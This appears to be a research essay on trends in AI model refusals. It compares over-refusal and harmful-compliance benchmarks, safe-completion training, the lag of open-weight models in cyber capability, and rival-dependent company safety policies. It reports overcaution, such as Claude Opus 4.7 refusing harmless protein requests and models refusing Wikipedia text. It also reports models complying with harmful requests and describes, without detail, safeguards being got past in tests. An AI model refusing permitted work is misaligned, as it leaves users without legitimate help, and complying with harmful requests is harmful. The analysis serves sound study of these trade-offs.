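| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Grok 4.20 discriminated best on both measures, although xAI's models are among the most permissive on contentious speech. A developer can evidently drop its limits on opinion while keeping those on biological weapons, so a trend in one subject does not reliably predict the trend in another.

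The ranking below Grok depends on what counts as dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks poor if it should refuse dual-use requests, but very good if it need only refuse openly harmful ones. The dual-use requests are all set in legitimate research, and someone who wants a protein that binds to a toxin may well be working on a treatment. A low *J* on these requests could therefore reflect a reasonable decision to help researchers.

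*J* also gives equal weight to both kinds of error. In the invented example, the model with the better *J* answers 20 dangerous requests, while the indiscriminate model answers 5. If one of those answers could contribute to an epidemic, the indiscriminate model might still be safer, even if it is annoying to use.

Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only one of 75 attempts at the openly harmful requests. All three are capable general-purpose models, so the weakest form of the argument, that at least one good model complies with nearly everything, is close to true of the models tested. The stronger claim, that all leading models do so, is clearly false, because the four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 refused every attempt at the same requests.

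Employees of Applied Scientific Intelligence built *RefusalBench*. The firm needs AI models for biological work and would benefit from fewer refusals. They point out that a refusal in an automated research pipeline stops every later step, which gives such customers an unusually strong reason to avoid strict models. Their interest may influence what they call over-refusal, but they have published their code and the 141 main requests. The three models that judged most of the responses also came from companies unconnected to the developers of the tested models.

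### Whether refusals are falling

The evidence for a decline is strongest on speech. A comparison by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, found fewer refusals than in 2024. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, from October 2025, tested repeatedly over several months whether models would reproduce Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. Refusals were already rare, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the system, and nearly all refusals to reproduce Wikipedia text are over-refusals.

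The most direct evidence that safeguards against harmful requests have weakened comes from *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), by Ford, Van Doren and Dix of Appen, a company that supplies AI training data. Professional testers wrote 726 requests designed to get past a model's safeguards, half in text alone and half with an image. Ford and colleagues gave these requests to four models and later to their four successors, and people rated how harmful each response was. The table shows the share of attempts that produced harmful content.

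| Older model → successor | Text only | With an image | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% | 9% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% | 62% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% | 39% → 34% |

The newer GPT and Claude models also gave far fewer flat refusals than the older ones. This fits the prediction that developers loosen their models and more harm gets through. But the two families with the worst records, Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen, became somewhat safer over the same period. All four developers compete for customers, so competition alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. It might still push strict developers to loosen and permissive ones to tighten until their models refuse at similar rates, but two generations are too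 few to establish that.

Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, so some of the measured change may come from the raters. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of results for the older models. The table above uses the set that covers all eight. With the other set, the increases for GPT and Claude would be larger.

The rise for GPT came entirely from requests with images. On text alone, GPT-5 produced harmful content slightly less often than GPT-4o. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, which used only text and made no special effort to get past safeguards, found a clearer improvement. The table below shows its results for 200 requests. The judge couldn't classify one response each from GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 and two from Claude Sonnet 3.7, so those rows add up to less than 200.

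| Model | Complied, fully or partly | Refused in its own words | Blocked by a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 157 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 176 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3 | 24 | 175 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 29 | 169 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34 | 159 | 7 |

OpenAI's newer models complied with about half as many harmful requests as GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused ten fewer requests than Sonnet 3.7, but a filter blocked seven others, so the number answered rose only from 29 to 34, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is also a small example of a developer's filter replacing some of the model's own refusals.

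Anthropic's models began refusing many more biology requests with Claude Opus 4.7. *RefusalBench* found no real difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and it kept all of Opus 4.6's refusals. Of the 23 requests, 21 were harmless ones about human proteins. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 33% to 77%, and *J* fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

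*RefusalBench* calls this a decline in calibration with no gain in safety. The decline is well supported, but the test could not have recorded a gain, because earlier Claude models already refused every dual-use request and *RefusalBench* did not try disguised requests, where a stricter system might do better. Still, a developer under strong pressure to please customers would be unlikely to start refusing so much harmless work.

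It is less clear that the change concerns safety training. In a follow-up run with different instructions, most of the Claude models' refusals were marked as filtered content, which is stronger evidence of a filter than the refusals' stock wording. Anthropic may have put a stricter filter around Opus 4.7. If so, the result is evidence that a company will accept lost business to prevent misuse, but it is little evidence of whether the model itself has become more or less willing to help.

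### How over-refusal can fall without more harmful compliance

We can picture a model as estimating how risky a request is and refusing if the estimate is above some threshold. A developer can reduce over-refusal by raising the threshold, which also lets through more of the dangerous requests, or by improving the estimate, so that fewer harmless requests look risky. A short example with invented numbers shows why we can't tell from a fall in over-refusal which change the developer made.

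| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 90% | 0.60 |
| Successor with a higher threshold | 10% | 70% | 0.60 |
| Successor with a better estimate | 10% | 92% | 0.82 |

Each successor cut over-refusal by two thirds, so a developer could advertise the same improvement for either one. Only a test that includes dangerous requests would show that one of them had become much less safe. *RefusalBench* reports that developers now openly compete on over-refusal, claiming fewer needless refusals with each generation of models. Competition on over-refusal alone rewards both kinds of change equally, and raising a threshold is presumably the easier one.

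*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones, using four public tests and more than seven million responses. Across the models, the correlation between these two error rates was −0.03, or practically zero. If the models differed only in their threshold for refusing, those that refused more harmless requests would have produced less unsafe content, and the correlation would have been strongly negative.

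Some of their results on OR-Bench, which contains requests that sound riskier than they are and some toxic requests, show the range.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe responses to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen-2.5-7B rarely refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, often did both. Even among models of similar size, those with low over-refusal rates can provide very good or very bad protection.

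With only 21 models, however, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41, so a moderate trade-off remains possible. Many of the models are small or old, and none of the leading proprietary ones are included. A weak link across different models also doesn't rule out a strong one within a single developer's line. A company that has already refined its model's judgement as far as it can may be able to reduce over-refusal only by raising the threshold for refusing, which would also let through more harmful requests.

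Al Hasan and Biswas also found that models from the same family behaved alike across generations. On a test about hate speech, Meta's Llama 2 refused 6.6% of harmless requests and Llama 3.1 refused 8.6%, while the family's rate of unsafe responses stayed below 0.12%. Alibaba's Qwen models kept refusing few harmless requests, and their unsafe responses became slightly rarer. Neither family drifted towards compliance, as both should have if competition were steadily pushing developers that way. But the sample has only a few generations per family, and companies that give their weights away may feel less commercial pressure than companies that sell access.

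### Safe help in place of a flat refusal

Developers can also change what a model does when it won't comply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes a method that bases safety training on the model's answer rather than the user's request. The older approach trained models to comply or refuse outright, depending on whether the request was judged acceptable. This works badly for dual-use requests, because the request doesn't reveal the user's intent. Safe-completion training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can without giving harmful detail.

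Suppose, to simplify, that the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A user asks how to get into a locked phone without the passcode. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. Full instructions for defeating the lock might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. An explanation of how to prove ownership to the manufacturer and regain access might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness. Its reward of 0.6 is the highest of the three, so training will favour it.

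Yuan and colleagues report that the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, made the model more helpful and safer, particularly on dual-use requests, and that its remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but *You Shouldn't Have Asked* provides some independent support. When GPT-4o declined a harmful request, it gave substantial safer help in 7% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 66%, while complying with about half as many of the harmful requests. The rate of safer help fell to 39% for GPT-5.3, and the cause can't be determined from the data.

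If this holds up, safety and customer satisfaction conflict less than the argument about competition assumes. Users dislike flat refusals much more than partial help, so a developer that replaces refusals with partial help can please its customers and still withhold the dangerous part. Customers who want the dangerous part will remain dissatisfied, but there are presumably far fewer of them.

Partial help is not always safe. In *RefusalBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of dual-use requests but gave partial, hedged answers to another 64%. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and partly answered at least a tenth of them. According to *RefusalBench*, these answers could range from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to a pointer towards harmless information, and nobody has yet checked which kinds are common. About a third of the partial answers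 from these nine models mentioned safety or misuse, but users can ignore a warning and still follow any instructions given.

The method also makes refusals harder to count. If a model answers the question about the phone with advice on proving ownership, a test that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" will record no refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* would count the same answer as a refusal, because the user didn't get what he asked for. As more developers adopt this kind of training, the first test will show refusals disappearing, though the second may show no change.

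### Changes after release

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *Longitudinal Monitoring* detected two such changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more content related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against anyone who distributes abortion drugs by mail. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that OpenAI was responding to political or legal risk. Both changes made a model stricter after customers had started using it, and testing each model only once would not have revealed either change.

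xAI changed a model in the other direction. Its Grok 4 Fast scored about 78% on SpeechMap, well below the company's usual results of over 90%. After SpeechMap published the score, someone at xAI asked for a new test. The company had altered the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The score rose to 94.1% with reasoning and 97.9% without it.

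This is unusually direct evidence that a developer monitors its refusals and acts to reduce them. However, xAI acted because of a low score in a public ranking, and nothing suggests that it was losing customers. The episode also shows that a refusal rate may be a poor measure of training, because rewriting a few instructions had as large an effect as many of the changes between generations described above. xAI could reverse that rewrite in an afternoon.

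*RefusalBench* found the same sensitivity in other companies' models. It reran 36 of its requests with four alternatives to its usual instructions, one of which told the model to refuse when in doubt. The overall refusal rates of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, mostly because of that one instruction. The two Claude models in the comparison varied by less than 7 points. Permissive models may therefore be capable of refusing, and their low refusal rates partly reflect a default that a business customer could change.

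### What could produce a trend besides competition

Even a clear, consistent fall in refusals could have causes other than competition. Better training reduces over-refusal. Government policy is another possible cause. *Longitudinal Monitoring* notes that in July 2025 the Trump administration announced a policy of giving federal contracts only to models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", which gave developers a reason to relax their limits on political speech whatever their competitors did. Some developers were also never strict. According to SpeechMap, Mistral has released models with few restrictions since its earliest days, so its high score can't be the result of loosening its restrictions over time.

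To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare cases with different amounts of it. For instance, they could check whether a developer loosens its limits on a subject soon after a permissive rival of similar quality appears, but not on subjects where no rival has changed. None of the tests described here was designed to do this. They record what models do at particular times, so evidence about the reasons has to come from other sources.

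Tests also become less useful with age. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not, and a good score may then reflect familiarity with the test. Scores can also reach a ceiling. Two developers now exceed 98% on SpeechMap, which leaves almost no room to record further loosening. *RefusalBench* had a similar problem with the Claude models, whose perfect record on dual-use requests meant it could not detect further tightening. Finally, a fixed list of questions covers only the dangers that worried people when they wrote it. A model could keep refusing every old question about viruses while helping with a new kind of misuse that no list yet contains.

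Using models as judges also makes results hard to compare, because the judges' standards differ and companies eventually withdraw the judge models. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge the same responses. The judges agreed closely about refusals of harmless requests but differed widely about what counted as harmful compliance. The trend in harmful compliance, which matters most for safety, is therefore the hardest to measure consistently. A difference between a 2024 figure and a 2026 figure from another test or judge may reflect the change of test or judge rather than a change in the models being tested.

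Finally, most of these tests reached the models through the interfaces that programmers use. Lipphardt and colleagues found that a company's public website may behave differently. A company could keep its consumer app strict to protect its reputation and give paying businesses looser access. It could also make the consumer app looser and business access stricter, if families and schools matter less to it than professional customers with legal departments. Either policy would be a response to the market, and a test that used only one interface would not detect the difference.

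## What one permissive or open-weight model changes

Three of the capable models in *RefusalBench* refused almost none of its openly harmful biology requests. People refused by a strict model can try a model like these instead. The substitution argument is that a refusal protects the public only to the extent that the best model that will help is worse, comes out later, costs more or is harder to use than the one that refused.

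A developer with strict limits could keep both those limits and its customers for years while a permissive rival answered every request the strict developer declined. This differs from the problem of strict developers weakening their own safety training.

Open-weight models matter most here because, after release, nobody can monitor every copy, suspend a user's account or recall the model. Users can also remove the model's safety training, so its original refusals do not limit what a determined person can get from it.

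### How much later the same help arrives

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that performed as well, and subtract one release date from the other. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to a composite index of difficult tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The gap in months therefore measures how much older the matched closed model is, but doesn't predict how long open models will take to match the best closed one.

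The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch AI's index of overall capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made its own measurements in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as has the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table adds three estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

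| Source | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
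| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so only AISI's can be compared over time. AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and by mid-2026 the gap on its tests had narrowed.

The measured gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. When CAISI tested them on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on public questions, so the unpublished test is probably the better measure of the gap.

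CAISI also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and reported that the gap between Chinese and US models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda, and cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. But AISI's results for the same model are not much better. It was five months behind on short cyber tasks, and on a long simulated attack it did worse than a closed model seven months older.

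### How much worse the help is

For many harmful requests, an older or weaker model is good enough. A fraudster who wants a convincing email gains little from the newest model. A strict developer's lead in quality protects people only from harmful tasks that permissive models can't yet do well.

Some cyberattacks are still in that category. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due for release. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models tried to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The leading models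 were able to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

But averages can overstate the protection. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder to repeat.

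In a later test by the security company A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in specially built web applications and GLM-5.3 found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Both matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic model and ran every model inside the company's own attack software, which may have made up for some models' weaknesses.

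### Cost and convenience

Permissive models are often cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack, at the developers' advertised prices, at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These prices are for models run on someone else's computers, where the host may keep records or apply filters.

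A person who wants complete privacy has to run the model at home, which means using a smaller one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so that person waits longer than the four-month estimate suggests.

Inconvenience is also becoming less of a barrier to using such models. In *Chinese AI startup Z.ai narrows gap with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Chen and Soni, 2026), Tiezhen Wang, formerly of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes GLM-5.2 as a "plug-and-play" product that works without further training. GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models in usage on OpenRouter.

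### What open-weight models refuse as released

Some open-weight models have had a lot of safety training by the time they are released. For *The Safety Divide*, ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave each of 17 open-weight models the same ten requests, ten times each. The models produced harmful content in 68% of responses to a request about untraceable guns and silencers, 44% to one for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops, and 14% to one for Holocaust denial material.

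ADL combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a score out of 100. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84 and Google's Gemma-3 scored 57. Of the two closed OpenAI models ADL tested for comparison, GPT-4o scored 94 and produced no harmful content, but GPT-5 scored 75, below Phi-4, and produced harmful content in 26% of responses. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 99 because it refused almost everything. Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't determine how strict the model is on release.

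ADL scored responses crudely, by searching them for refusal phrases and for words such as "weapon" and "racist", with some human review. This can penalise a model that discusses a subject safely, and ADL suggests that GPT-5's tendency to give partial answers may explain its low score. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, which judged whole responses, found GPT-5 the stricter of the two. Nearly all the addresses Gemma-3 supplied were wrong. ADL describes its work as an exploratory case study, and many of the models were small, so the study is weak evidence about how much real help a user could get.

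CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 is more informative because it compares requests that state a malicious aim with requests that don't. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious aim, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But it never refused in ten long tasks that involved building attacks without a stated malicious aim. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than US ones. The model's safety training was intact in all of these tests.

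Z.ai has shown some restraint. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most cyber-capable models.

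The delay appears to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government institutes had found something similar with Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

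### What a four-month lead prevents

Suppose that in January a strict developer releases the first model able to help with some harmful task, and that the model always refuses. An open-weight model with the same ability arrives in May and always helps. Each month, 100 people ask the strict model for this help, and a share *d* of them will look for another model if it refuses. Over *T* months, with a gap of *g* months, the refusals prevent

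100 × [*g* + (1 − *d*)(*T* − *g*)]

attempts. Until the open-weight model arrives, they stop everyone. Afterwards they stop only the people who give up. The table shows how many of the first year's 1,200 attempts the refusals prevent, using invented values for *d*.

| Share who look for another model | Gap of 4 months | Gap of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 960 | 1,050 |
| 90% | 480 | 750 |
| 100% | 400 | 700 |

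The length of the gap, *g*, hardly matters if most people give up when a model refuses. If nearly everyone is determined, almost all the protection comes from the gap, and refusals prevent little once it closes. For a task that permissive models can already do, *g* is zero and a refusal stops only the people who give up.

The strict developer's later models will have new abilities, and a new four-month period of protection will begin with each one. As long as the developer keeps its lead, there will be some tasks that only models like its own can do, but the protection for any particular task is temporary.

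GLM-5.3 is a real example. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and gave access only to selected defenders. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind, which implies a gap of about five months. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 7 month gap would instead place GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Both assessments may be right, since a model can build some complete attacks and still score lower across a wide range of cyber tasks.

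### Reasons a refusal may still matter

Much misuse may be casual. Someone who angrily asks for help harassing a former partner might drop the idea after a refusal, and might not know which other model would comply. If so, *d* is small, and refusals prevent much harm however many permissive models exist. This is plausible, but none of the user studies described earlier tracked what people with harmful aims did after a refusal. People who give up easily are also less likely to be planning the most serious crimes.

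There is better evidence that the strongest models matter most for the gravest harms, at least for cyberattacks. Kimi K3 fell far short of the leading models on the hardest steps of those attacks. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other subjects. *RefusalBench* can't show whether the same is true in biology, because it compared how often models refuse requests, not how useful their answers would be to someone making a weapon.

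Delay can also give defenders time. Anthropic reports that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available. In the example above, if defenders used the four months to halve the task's chance of success, 120 of the 240 people who got help elsewhere would fail.

But finding a flaw protects no one until users install the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so releasing many fixes in a short time can briefly increase the danger.

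Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, so defenders had its help while others didn't. A model that refused all security work would have delayed attackers without helping anyone prepare. Delay also helps less where defences take years to build, as they may against a new pathogen.

Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same tools could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic in the article, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

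### When availability becomes a reason to relax

A permissive model can also make strict developers less strict. In the inequality *r* > *s* × *h*, a developer that cares about the public might define *h* as only the harm its own compliance would add. If another model already gives the same help, that added harm looks close to zero, while the lost revenue, *r*, is unchanged. The developer relaxes its restrictions, and its rivals can then point to two models that comply instead of one. Some companies' safety policies explicitly allow them to take rivals' models into account.

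Politicians apply the same reasoning to regulation. In June 2026, while the US government was restricting Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argued that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was as good as the US models then available and that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down". The government lifted the restrictions soon afterwards, but Chen and Soni's account doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was the reason. Some experts told them that the restrictions and a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had increased demand for GLM-5.2. This is evidence that ordinary customers will switch to an open-weight model when they can't get a closed one, but it doesn't show that they switch because a closed model refuses their requests.

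The reasoning is also flawed because help that is available somewhere has not necessarily reached everyone who would use it. In the example with a four-month gap, where 30% of people look elsewhere, 240 people get help in the first year if the strict developer keeps refusing. If it starts complying in May because the help is already available, the 70 people a month who would otherwise have given up also get help, and the total rises to 800.

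## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

In 2023 Anthropic said in its safety policy that a rival's dangerous model would not justify a dangerous model of its own. It has since abandoned that position, and in 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Because the companies wrote these policies themselves, the policies are direct evidence that rivals influence their safety rules. They are weaker evidence about whether models refuse requests, because most of them cover when a company may train or release a model.

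### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Version 1.0, effective 19 September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels that specified the protections required for each degree of dangerous capability (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to protect them.

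Anthropic measured danger against what people could already do without advanced AI. A model's level could therefore fall if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But in a footnote, Anthropic excluded information available from other companies' language models, in order to avoid a race to the bottom. It wrote that the fact that other models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

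Anthropic had largely reversed this by 14 May 2025, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect. Under a footnote in that version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, since Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This exception was in place nine months before the company dropped the pause.

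The pause in version 2.2 was also narrow. Anthropic would stop training more capable models only until it had strengthened its security against theft of their weights. It could then resume training even if its protections against misuse by customers were unfinished. For a model already on sale, it would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects, and would withdraw the model only if those failed. Among measures that were safe enough, it would choose the ones that "minimize changes to customer experience".

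### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (effective 24 February 2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. The table lists these promises as they appear in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (effective 8 July 2026).

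| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those rivals' protections, delaying if necessary |
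| A rival has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

The table omits the case where competition would be most dangerous, in which Anthropic and a careless rival are both close to such a model. Neither of the first two commitments applies in that case. A single careless rival is enough to rule out the second, because it requires strong evidence about every rival. As in the repeated game between two sellers, such a commitment ends once any one company stops being careful.

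In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too, and the current wording is that it "would strongly consider pausing". This allows the company to pause but does not require it to.

Anthropic's planned protections against chemical and biological weapons do not depend on what rivals do. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its present protections or improve on them. But its plan for novel weapons has become weaker. In version 2.2 of its policy, the company expected its models to need a higher, not yet defined, level of protection once they could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In version 3.4, it promises protections at least as strong as the present ones, extended to more uses. A standard that would hold even against well-funded expert teams is now a recommendation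 for the industry.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

In a post published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that parts of the old policy had worked. The policy had pushed the company to develop better filters for questions about biological weapons, at a cost it considered reasonable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic was assessing its own policy, but the rival policies exist and give some support to the idea of a race to the top.

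Anthropic gave three reasons for changing course. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, it thought the protections needed at higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its own highest security standard for model weights currently unachievable.

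Anthropic's new policy adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic's executives described the competitive motive more directly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had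 made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

Karnofsky identifies a real weakness in the old rule. A company that must stop work if it finds a danger has a reason not to find one, and ambiguous tests make it easy to reach the conclusion it prefers. Removing the requirement to stop could make its risk assessments more honest. But if the company can report a serious danger and keep working, readers of the report have to rely on embarrassment or regulation to make it act.

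Chris Painter, director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told TIME that he welcomed the emphasis on published risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases gradually without setting off an alarm. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* repeats his remarks.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions:

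- it would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed;
- it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- it would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The last condition limits how far safeguards could fall. For example, if three developers blocked 90%, 80% and 40% of attempts at some serious misuse, the clause would let the first loosen its safeguards, but not to 40% or below. If the second had the same clause, both could end up just above 40%, and they could go lower only if the third loosened first. The clause therefore can't start a decline by itself, but it can let other developers weaken their safeguards almost to the level of the weakest.

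OpenAI itself assesses whether a change meets the third condition, and the result depends largely on whether it counts the people who would have given up after a refusal. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, with oversight from a board committee.

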